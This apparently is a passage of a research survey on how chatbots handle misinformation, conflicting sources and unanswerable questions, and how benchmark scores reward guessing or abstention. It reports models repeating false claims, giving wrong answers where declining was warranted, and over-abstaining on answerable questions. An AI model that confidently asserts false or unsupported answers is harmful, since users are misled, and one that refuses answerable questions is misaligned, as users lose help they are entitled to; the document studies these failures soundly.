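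A chatbot can answer every prompt without repeating many false claims. In the August 2025 results, as listed by the technology news site The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. Since none of them declined to answer, Claude must have corrected the claim about 90% of the time. Each chatbot received only 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% is three responses, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is unlikely to be chance. A year earlier, Perplexity had corrected every claim.

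The newer results are mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, about four times the failure rate in the NPR test. Part of the gap is probably due to NewsGuard's prompts, some of which are designed to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the grounds that people use chatbots this way.

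The age of a claim probably matters too. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading and notes that chatbots begin to cite debunks as they appear. Some narratives in the NPR test were about eight months old. A system may therefore need to be more cautious about a story in its first days than a few months later.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these findings. AI companies use its data to train models and build safeguards, and NewsGuard promotes its own AI answer product by citing the 35% figure. Its counts are still useful because it defines the categories clearly, but independent audits with the same three categories would be better evidence.

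### Presenting the competing answers

The low recall on NATCONFQA suggests that models often fail to report real disagreements unless told to. When a claim is false, though, giving both sides can do harm by making a fabrication look like one side of a debate.

Talbot and Olson describe a claim from June 2025 that shows how easily this could happen. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media posts said that a Chinese military cargo plane had turned off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. The posts included a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 of a route flown by the Luxembourg airline Cargolux. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au carried the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

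A response that listed both sides with their sources would have set two established news outlets against a denial from the airline, which had an obvious motive to deny the claim. NewsGuard itself rated the two outlets 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability. Many readers would have believed the false version. The flight history settled the matter by showing that none of the flights in question had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, which Flightradar24 confirmed.

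The response therefore has to give the evidence for each answer, as well as its source. Listing 1963 and 1998 side by side would suggest that the basketball player's birth year is uncertain. Adding that he won championships in the early 1990s shows that 1998 is wrong. If the system can't find such evidence, it should at least say which claim is unconfirmed.

Naming the source does help readers who recognise it. According to NewsGuard, a later audit found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when asked in the voice of typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time. Readers who knew those outlets might discount the answer, but others might trust it more because it had a citation.

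NewsGuard's categories leave little room for reporting uncertainty. "Some outlets report this, but nobody has confirmed it" might count as misinformation with a caveat, and "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" counts as a non-response. This classification is reasonable for claims already disproved. But on the first day of the cargo plane story, before anyone had checked the flight history, "unconfirmed" may have been the best answer available.

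### How users react to hidden claims and refusals

Instead of reporting a doubtful claim, a system can remove it or make it vaguer. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested how this affects trust. They showed 148 people AI-written biographical answers in one of five versions. For a sentence saying that someone studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950, with the move in doubt, the versions were:

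- **Baseline:** the original sentence, unmarked.
- **Transparent:** the doubtful part highlighted in orange.
- **Attention:** the reliable part highlighted in blue.
- **Opaque:** "He studied architecture [..]".
- **Ambiguity:** he studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s.

Each participant completed four tasks. People trusted the opaque and ambiguity versions more than the others, and rated the quality of their answers about as highly. The difference in trust is somewhat surprising because the transparent version gives readers more information. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study in which an AI system that highlighted its own likely mistakes confused people, who felt that it shouldn't show those mistakes at all.

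Greater trust is an improvement only if the remaining text is accurate. In this experiment it was, because people had labelled which facts were false and the researchers corrected the vaguer versions by hand. A live system would sometimes remove a true claim and keep a false one, and readers might then trust the false claim more than they would in the unmarked original.

Six people whom Do and Geyer interviewed while designing the study mostly preferred replacing omitted text with "[..]" to removing it unmarked, because they wanted to know that something was missing. But readers can't tell from the marker what kind of thing the system left out. In "Michael Jordan was born in 1963 [..]", the missing text could be a false year or another person.

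Making an answer vaguer doesn't always help. "In the 1950s" is still wrong if he moved in 1948. An answer covering both 1963 and 1998 would say that Jordan was born in the second half of the twentieth century, which is true but useless to most people who ask.

Hedging may be a better option when the answer is probably right. Do and Geyer cite Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's overreliance on the system and improved their judgements about the correct answer. This result is more useful than a change in trust because it measures whether people reached the right answer.

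If the system declines altogether, the way it declines affects how users react. Do and Geyer describe a study by Wester and colleagues (2024) in which people were less frustrated and more satisfied when a system offered to discuss something related than when it only said that it couldn't help.

People's satisfaction with a refusal doesn't show where they turn next, which determines how much harm the refusal does. The NPR test gives a rough idea of what they would find if they used a search engine for a question about foreign propaganda. Most first pages of results contained something true, but 15% offered only false information. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit included claims about Moldova's upcoming election. A voter who asks about such a rumour and gets a refusal could easily land on a page that supports it. A refusal that points to the election authority's website would carry less risk and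 follow the style that people preferred.

### Asking what the user meant

A question such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, and the user could say which one they meant. Cattan and colleagues left clarifying questions out of their scheme because they wanted a single approach for all types of conflict. They had the system give a combined answer instead. That works well here, since the user can read "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state" faster than they could answer a question.

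Asking is more useful when there are too many possible answers to list, or when the wrong one could do harm. Suppose the system could guess the intended meaning with probability *p*, or ask and then answer correctly. If asking costs the user *k* points in time and annoyance, it is better when

1 − *k* > *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

With *p* = 0.8 and *L* = 1, guessing is worth 0.6 points, so the system should ask only if *k* is below 0.4. With *L* = 3, guessing is worth 0.2 points, so the system should ask if *k* is below 0.8. A pharmacist can therefore easily justify asking which of two similarly named drugs a patient takes, but asking which of two films with the same title someone means may not be justified.

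Current models seem to ask for clarification too rarely. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on underspecified questions such as the one about Georgia. They counted a response as correct if it declined, asked for clarification or otherwise avoided committing to one answer. The models did this only 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. The automatic grader may have rejected responses that gave both capitals, so these figures may understate how often the models noticed the ambiguity.

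A clarifying question doesn't help with misinformation. Even after the user specifies "the basketball player", the system still has to choose between 1963 and 1998 as his birth year. The question can also mislead the user. If the system mistakes the false year for a sign of another person and asks, "Do you mean the Michael Jordan born in 1963 or the one born in 1998?", it suggests a second person who doesn't exist.

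### Searching further, and when to stop

More searching can resolve a conflict if a better source exists. For example, a newer page can show how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, and a fact-check in another language can show whether a rumour is true. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that finding such fact-checks is one reason to start with a chatbot on an unfamiliar subject. But some questions have no answer, and a model that keeps searching may eventually find something that looks like an answer but isn't.

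Xie and colleagues call this over-searching, which they define as continuing to search after more searching has stopped improving the result. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not. The two halves were similar in length and subject, so that models couldn't tell them apart by style. Each model answered with no search and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. The table shows the averages.

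| Type and unanswerable example | Answerable questions right, no search | Answerable questions right, search | Unanswerable questions declined, no search | Unanswerable questions declined, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown: "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise: "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Underspecified: "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |

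Search helped models with answerable questions but made them less likely to decline unanswerable ones. The averages exaggerate the second effect because most of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Overall, the other eight models declined 50.2% of unanswerable questions with search, down from 52.7% without it. The increase in right answers was much larger, so searching at least once is worthwhile for most questions.

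Extra searches soon stop improving accuracy. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches that o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, the first one improved its answers most, and accuracy levelled off after about seven. With more searches, the model kept getting worse at declining unanswerable questions and kept using more resources. The highest use was by a version of o4-mini built for long research tasks, which used more than 221 times as many resources per correct response as GPT-4o-mini did without search. This measure combines the text read, the text written and the number of searches.

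The cause seems to be that people write far more about what is known than about what isn't. For the unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents gave any sign that there was no answer. Models declined to answer 89–99% of the time when they retrieved only such documents, but 16–20% of the time when they retrieved only documents that seemed to support an answer. Expanding the collection with documents stating that a question had no answer raised the rate of declining by only 3.6 points on average, possibly because the retriever rarely ranked them highly.

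NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots stopped declining because they began to search the web. In Xie and colleagues' tests, adding search reduced abstention by only a few points for most models, far less than the fall from 31% to 0% in the audits, so developers probably also trained or instructed their chatbots to decline less. However, search may have had a larger effect in the audits, because false news stories usually come with many pages that support them, and the models Xie and colleagues tested rarely declined in those conditions.

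Telling models that they may abstain helped more than changing the documents. With this instruction, six models with search abstained on 60.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. If the lost right answers became abstentions, the instruction improves the overall score at *L* = 3 once about 5% of questions are unanswerable, and at *L* = 1 once 13% are. Giving the models examples of good abstentions raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 63.4%, with slightly lower accuracy on answerable ones (69.6%).

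None of these instructions specifies which search a model should make next. In the cargo plane case, a search for more coverage would have found more outlets repeating the story, while a search for the plane's flight history could have disproved it. A system that finds two conflicting answers should therefore look for evidence that would distinguish between them, and report the conflict if a few searches find none.

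## How the choice of score decides which system looks best

A system that answers everything, one that declines when unsure and one that hardly ever answers can each come first in a comparison, depending on the score. Suppose three systems receive the same 100 questions, each with one correct answer:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 40 |
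| C | 10 | 0 | 90 |

For simplicity, assume all three are the same model with different confidence thresholds. A answers everything, B answers the 60 questions it is most confident about, and C answers only the top 10. B therefore withholds 15 answers that would have been right and 25 that would have been wrong. C withholds 60 right ones and 30 wrong ones.

| Score | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
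| Accuracy (right answers among all questions) | 70% | 55% | 10% | A |
| Selective accuracy (right answers among those given) | 70% | 92% | 100% | C |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 | A |
| Points per question, *L* = 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |
| Points per question, *L* = 3 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | B |
| Points per question, *L* = 19 | −5.00 | −0.40 | 0.10 | C |

Selective accuracy counts only the questions a system answers, so system C would still score 100% if it answered one question correctly and declined the other 99. Accuracy, by contrast, gives a system no credit for abstaining, even when its answer would have been wrong.

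### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Most influential benchmarks score systems by accuracy or something close to it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own questions.

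Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. Saying "I don't know" can therefore score lower than giving a partly made-up answer.

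Some tests reward abstention. HELM's separate safety leaderboard includes questions designed to expose prejudice, such as which of two people of different religions planted a bomb, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But AI companies mostly advertise results from the headline benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers also use such scores to choose data and training methods.

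Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrates how accuracy can mislead:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Its higher accuracy doesn't seem to come from greater knowledge, because when both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. In the original test, even a small penalty for each wrong answer, anything above about 0.08 points, puts GPT-5-mini first.

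### Why F1 encourages guessing

In practice, F1 also encourages a lot of guessing, even though it looks like a compromise between selective accuracy and accuracy. It combines precision with recall, which is the same as accuracy when every question has one correct answer.

The formula F1 = 2*D*/(*N* + *S*) shows why. As before, *D* of the *N* answers given are correct, out of *S* correct answers available. Suppose a system could add one more answer, which has probability *p* of being correct. On average, this adds 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises when

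(2*D* + 2*p*)/(*N* + *S* + 1) > 2*D*/(*N* + *S*), which simplifies to *p* > *D*/(*N* + *S*) = F1/2.

If the best F1 that a system can reach is *F*\*, it reaches it by giving every answer with a probability above *F*\*/2 and leaving out the rest. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5. F1 therefore never rewards a system for demanding more than 50% confidence, however harmful a wrong answer may be. (The derivation treats *D* and *N* as totals over many questions, so it is only approximate for a single short list.)

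This explains why A narrowly beats B on F1. A gives 40 more answers than B, and only 15 of them (37.5%) are right. But half of B's F1 is about 34%, and adding answers raises F1 when the share that are right is above that level, so A scores slightly higher. With *L* = 3, an answer would need a 75% chance of being right to be worth including.

The threshold also falls as questions get harder. If conflicting documents reduce a system's best F1 from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold falls from 40% to 20%. To maximize F1, the system should then include answers that are less likely to be correct, even though a developer worried about misinformation would probably want it to be more careful.

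A variant called F-beta lets the evaluator give recall more or less weight than precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × *D*/(*N* + β²*S*).

By the same reasoning, the threshold for F-beta is *F*\*/(1 + β²), where *F*\* is now the best attainable F-beta. Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a lower β favours precision. With β = 0.5, B scores 0.81, A 0.70 and C 0.36. C leads only when β is below about 0.11, B leads from there to about 0.93, and A leads above that.

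F-beta can therefore favour caution, but β alone doesn't determine how much. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 80% for a system whose best score is 1, but about 65% for one whose best score is 0.81, which is B's score. Two systems with different best scores are therefore in effect tested with different penalties for a wrong answer, even when β is the same.

### Penalty scores and where the ranking changes

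The threshold for a penalty score depends only on *L*, so it is the same for every system and every set of questions. In the example, A scores 0.70 − 0.30*L* points per question, B scores 0.55 − 0.05*L*, and C scores 0.10. A scores highest when *L* is below 0.6, B when it is between 0.6 and 9, and C when it is above 9. When *L* is above about 2.3, A also scores lower than a system that never answers.

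Effective reliability is the name for the penalty score with *L* = 1, which is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, used it alongside selective accuracy, which they call reliable accuracy, to compare ways of deciding when a model should abstain. Two of their own methods illustrate how far these scores can diverge:

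- **Cooperate:** the system collects comments on a proposed answer, and a judge model uses them to accept or reject it. In one version, the comments come from the same model acting as an expert in different fields.
- **Compete:** other models write passages supporting rival answers. The system abstains if these passages change the original model's answer in most cases.

With ChatGPT on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Compete had a selective accuracy of 94.7% and this version of Cooperate had 84.1%. But Cooperate had a higher effective reliability, at 0.436 compared with 0.306 for Compete. These figures imply that Compete answered about 34% of the questions and Cooperate about 64%. Compete is the better choice only if *L* is above about 2.6.

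Feng and colleagues report that their methods had the highest selective accuracy in 9 of 12 combinations of model and test. This score ignores how many questions a method declines. A method that answers only a third of the questions could suit a use where errors are very harmful, but selective accuracy alone isn't enough to show that.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, but publishing three numbers, the shares of questions a system answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, would let readers apply their own.

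### Scoring the decision to abstain

Effective reliability depends on both a model's knowledge and its decisions about when to answer. To judge the decisions separately, Feng and colleagues also check whether each withheld answer would have been right. They treat abstention as a way of detecting wrong answers, so its precision is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, and its recall is the share of all wrong answers, given or withheld, that the system withheld. Abstention F1 combines the two.

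B withholds 40 answers, of which 25 would have been wrong, so its abstention precision is 62.5%. It withholds 25 of the 30 wrong answers, so its recall is 83%, and its abstention F1 is 0.71. C withholds all 30 wrong answers but also 60 right ones, so its abstention F1 is 0.50. A never abstains, so its abstention F1 is 0.

A simpler measure, abstain accuracy, is the share of questions on which the system was right to answer or right to abstain. It is 70% for A, 80% for B and 40% for C. Abstain accuracy always ranks systems built on the same model in the same order as effective reliability does. In the example, every system's abstain accuracy is 30 points above its effective reliability, because the underlying model would get 30 questions wrong if it answered every question.

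Both abstention measures can be badly misleading when used to compare different models. A model that would get every question wrong, and declines them all, has an abstention F1 of 1 and an abstain accuracy of 100%. The measures are useful for comparing ways of deciding when a single model should abstain, but a customer who used them to choose a model could end up with one that can't answer any of the questions correctly.

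In GRAB-RAG, the test that compared missing with misleading evidence, Setiawan measures two error rates separately. One is how often a system answers when it should abstain. The other, over-abstention, is how often it abstains when it should answer.

If the example's 30 would-be wrong answers are the ones the systems should withhold, the rates are:

| System | Answers when it should abstain | Abstains when it should answer |
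|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 17% | 21% |
| C | 0% | 86% |

The table describes each system clearly but doesn't show which is best, because that depends on *L* and on how often the system should abstain in real use.

In GRAB-RAG, whether a system should abstain depends only on the evidence, so any answer counts as a failure when the documents are misleading, even a correct one. Suppose the only page with a birth year for the basketball player Michael Jordan gives 1998, and the system ignores it and answers 1963 from memory. The system fails the test even though 1963 is correct. Setiawan argues that the benchmark tests whether a system detects unreliable documents, and that a right answer could be luck. The rule makes little difference to the small models in that study, which rarely answered correctly when the documents were misleading. It would be unfair to a larger model that can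 reliably correct the documents' errors.

### Scoring the confidence behind the answers

Other scores measure how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the risk–coverage curve averages the error rate over every possible level of coverage, so lower is better. A, B and C have the same area because they are the same model with the same confidence scores, even though one of them answers 100 questions and another answers 10.

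The same problem appears in Setiawan's results. The area was 0.434 with a plain instruction to abstain and 0.451 when the system also compared its answer with the model's memory. Yet the memory comparison made the system decline about half the questions it had previously answered correctly. A developer can use the area to help choose a confidence score before setting a threshold, but can't use it to judge whether the threshold is good.

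Coverage at fixed accuracy is easier to interpret. The evaluator picks a target accuracy, such as 90%, and finds the largest share of questions that a system can answer while meeting it. A, B and C tie on this score too, because they share a model and the evaluator replaces each system's threshold with their own. The model can answer all 100 questions at a target of 70%. At 90%, it can answer at least 60, because B answers 60 and gets 92% of them right.

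This score can also reward poor guesses, because the target applies to average accuracy. If the right answers among the 40 that B withholds are spread evenly, the model could answer 76 questions with just over 80% accuracy. The last 16 answers would each have only a 37.5% chance of being right, but the other 60 would keep the average above the target. A system following a penalty rule with an 80% threshold would leave all 16 out.

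Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why calibration error doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. A model has no calibration error if it answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. If it states 0% confidence but answers every question correctly, it has the largest possible calibration error, although it never misleads anyone who ignores the confidence figure.

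Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses all the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". The score is

(*p*(right) − *p*(wrong)) × (1 − *p*(don't know)).

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 40%. The first gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", while the second gives 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second scores +0.12. Burns argues that penalty scores don't capture this difference because they count all answers on the same side of the threshold the same.

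That objection applies if each model gives only its most likely option, which is correct in both cases. But if the evaluator samples many answers from each model, an ordinary penalty score with *L* = 1 also separates them, averaging −0.19 for the first and +0.19 for the second. The extra factor in Burns's formula lowers the second model's score because it gives "I don't know" a high probability, which seems to work against the aim of encouraging honest uncertainty. Burns's formula also requires the model's probabilities and a fixed list of options, so it is hard to use on a search assistant that writes free text.

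### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

One widely followed benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. Researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built it from 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

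Another model sorts each response into one of four categories. For example, if the correct energy content of a type of coal coke is 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The benchmark then reports three measures:

- **Accuracy:** correct answers as a share of all questions.
- **Net score:** the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly, times 100. This is effective reliability on a scale from −100 to 100.
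- **Hallucination rate:** incorrect answers as a share of all questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

The hallucination rate measures how often a system gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to the questions it doesn't answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all its answers that are wrong. In the example, A's rate is 100%, although 70% of its answers are right, because it never declines to answer. B's rate is 5 out of 45, or 11%, and C's is 0%.

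Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the standings as of November 1, 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures are enough to work out the remaining ones for the first and third of these models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
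|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

The most accurate model therefore has a high hallucination rate. It answers more questions correctly, but when it can't answer one correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Excluding partially correct answers, about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

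Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 9.4 more questions per 100 correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17.4 more wrongly, so Gemini 4 Carbon comes first if the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is above roughly 0.54. At *L* = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 0.45 points per question and Claude Fable 5.1 about 0.02. Someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon looks better for most other uses where the model answers from memory alone.

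A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful, since a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. Judging by its name, the model has only about a billion parameters, so it probably answers few questions correctly and declines nearly all the others.

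Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the newer version, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. That may still be a good result, but a model that could answer very few questions correctly might have the same hallucination rate.

The net score handles this better, since a system that never answers gets 0. When the benchmark launched, though, a score of 0 would have placed fourth out of 36 models, and the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The current leader scores 54, which is a large improvement, especially since the newer version of the benchmark lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

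Oddly, the hallucination rate goes up when a model correctly answers a question that it previously declined, because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the number of questions not answered correctly falls. For Claude Fable 5.1, one such answer per 100 questions would raise the rate from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, or by about 2 percentage points.

This matters because the hallucination rate counts towards a general ranking of AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's main index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. For a model with Claude Fable 5.1's results, replacing that abstention with a right answer would add 0.10 points through accuracy and subtract about 0.11 through the hallucination rate. The index does penalise some wrong answers, unlike most of the benchmarks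 in Kalai and colleagues' survey. Using the net score instead would keep that penalty without discouraging right answers.

### Testing retrieval products with unanswerable questions

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial retrieval products, from OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and their own company, CustomGPT.ai, using a score that penalized wrong answers. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, gave every product the same 1,000 documents, and asked it every question three times. A wrong answer lost 4 points, so answering was worthwhile only when the answer had at least an 80% chance of being right. The researchers didn't tell the products about the penalty because they wanted to measure their default behavior.

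For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues kept these questions to test whether the products would report that the answer was missing. Any answer to one of them lost 4 points, even if it was true, because it couldn't have come from the documents. The table shows the scores under this rule and the scores recalculated to count true answers as right.

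| Measure | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Selective accuracy | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Answered when the documents had no answer | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Published score, *L* = 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| Published score, *L* = 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| Published score, *L* = 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |
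| True answers count as right, *L* = 1 | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| True answers count as right, *L* = 4 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.777 |
| True answers count as right, *L* = 9 | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.665 |

The products have nearly the same selective accuracy, but Gemini's has the highest accuracy. Under the published rule, OpenAI's product leads at every penalty *L* tested, and CustomGPT.ai's overtakes Gemini's between *L* = 4 and *L* = 9. If true answers count as right, Gemini's product leads at *L* = 1, OpenAI's overtakes it at about *L* = 2, and CustomGPT.ai's is still last at *L* = 9. How 18 of the 1,000 questions are scored therefore affects which product comes first and which comes last.

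Which rule is better depends on what the customer wants. A law firm that asks what its own contracts contain needs answers from those contracts, so an answer from the model's memory is a failure even if it is true. Someone looking up a public fact mainly wants the right answer. Even by that standard, Gemini's answers to the 18 questions weren't worth giving at *L* = 4. It answered 53 of 54 attempts and got 33 right and 20 wrong, which would lose 47 points overall.

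According to do Rosario and colleagues, products that always answer should do worse with private documents, because the model is unlikely to have memorized the missing facts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The ranking also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. At *L* = 4, the published difference between the scores of Gemini's product and CustomGPT.ai's could easily be due to chance, and the scores would be equal if about 2.6% of the questions, instead of 1.8%, had no answer in the documents.

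The researchers had an obvious interest in the result, but their product didn't come first, and they released their data so that others could check it. The comparison also put their CustomGPT.ai product at one disadvantage, because the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents didn't help and theirs was not. That instruction makes Gemini's 98.1% answer rate more striking.

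CustomGPT.ai's lower accuracy seems to come mainly from its search. It cited no source in 258 of the 289 cases where it declined a question the documents could answer. Better search could therefore recover many of these answers without making the product less cautious.

Declining whenever the search finds nothing would have prevented almost none of the wrong answers on questions that the documents could answer. On those questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers came with sources, and all of Gemini's had retrieved text attached. The test also included no planted misinformation, so a high score is weak evidence that a product can reject a false document.

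## Reference answers, test questions and graders

Even after choosing a score, an evaluator has to decide which answers count as correct, which questions to ask and how to classify each response. Suppose one document gives a company's revenue as $10 million, another gives $12 million, and a system reports both figures and says that they disagree. This response would be correct under NATCONFQA, the dataset of real disagreements. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) requires a refusal when documents contradict each other like this, so the same response would fail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, so its grader might count the response as an abstention.

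### Where the correct answers come from

Swapping one name or number in a passage is the easiest way to make a false document, and the evaluator knows which answer is false. But the method works only for some questions. In GRAB-RAG, a test of missing and misleading evidence, Setiawan could make a clean swap for 66.0% of the HotpotQA questions and only 40.4% of those from Natural Questions. Swaps also can't reproduce the false explanations and misleading arguments that are common in real misinformation.

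The quality of the false documents can change what a study finds. Setiawan cites work by Longpre and colleagues (2021), in which models given swapped passages tended to answer from memory. Xie and colleagues (2024), not the team that studied over-searching, found that leading models readily followed contradictory documents that were coherent and convincing. The models in the earlier work apparently answered from memory because the swaps were crude.

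Trained assessors can instead label false pages that people published. The pages in HealthContradict come from yearly contests on health misinformation, for which NIST assessors judged ordinary web pages. One page claims that vaping "is not something harmful at all". Medical evidence often conflicts because studies cover different patients, as Han and colleagues point out, but the benchmark accepts only "yes" or "no". A response that says a treatment works for some patients can't be counted as correct, even if it is the most accurate one. Each question also comes with one page on each side, so the test can't show what happens when most pages are right.

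Using natural disagreements avoids the need for artificial falsehoods, but such disagreements are hard to find. For NATCONFQA, Nachshoni and colleagues found 477 disputed claims in a health collection, but these covered only 55 topics, so they kept one claim per topic. Annotators confirmed that the evidence conflicted. A separate reviewer checked 40 of the finished questions and accepted 93% of the answers and 92% of the pairs marked as conflicting. These labels are accurate enough to show that models leave out many answers, since the recall scores were far below 93%. The labels don't indicate which side is right, so researchers can't use them to test whether a system rejects misinformation.

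*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong labels most often came from the rules used to build a benchmark. For example, a rule can mark a response as wrong because someone inserted an error into it, even if it is still the better response. Other labels were wrong because a benchmark copied mistakes from an older dataset, or because a question had no single best answer.

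### When the list of valid answers is incomplete

If a reference list gives the birth years of two Michael Jordans, 1963 and 1956, but leaves out a third, the benchmark counts that person's correct birth year as a false positive, so systems look less accurate than they are. For example, if a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are true, and the list contains 80% of the true ones, the benchmark marks 72 answers right and 28 wrong. With an error penalty of *L* = 3, the system should score 0.60 points per answer, but its measured score is −0.12, which is worse than never answering.

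The same problem makes a benchmark reward too much caution. Let *c* be the share of valid answers that the list contains. If the gaps in the list are unrelated to the system's confidence, an answer with probability *p* of being valid has only a probability of *cp* of being marked correct. Giving it improves the measured score when

*cp* > *t*, which means *p* > *t*/*c*.

For *t* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.8, the system should give an answer only if it is about 94% sure, instead of 75%. If the list contains 75% of the valid answers or fewer, no answer is worth giving. The list is probably most likely to miss obscure answers, such as the professor's 1956, which cautious systems already tend to leave out.

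Checking precision against the passages, as Nachshoni and colleagues do, partly avoids marking correct answers wrong when the reference list omits them, but it also gives credit for false answers copied from the passages. A person could instead check each unlisted answer before marking it wrong, which adds work only for those answers.

### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

A test favors cautious systems if most of its questions are unanswerable, and systems that guess if its questions are answerable. The table shows hypothetical rates for two systems.

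| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: answered | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 85% | 5% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Cautious | 62% | 2% | 36% | 10% | 90% |

If every answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, the average scores at *L* = 1 are:

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
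| 25% | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Neither system's behavior changes between the rows, but the bold one scores higher when fewer than 25% of the questions are unanswerable and lower when more are. At *L* = 3, the two systems tie when about 7% of the questions are unanswerable.

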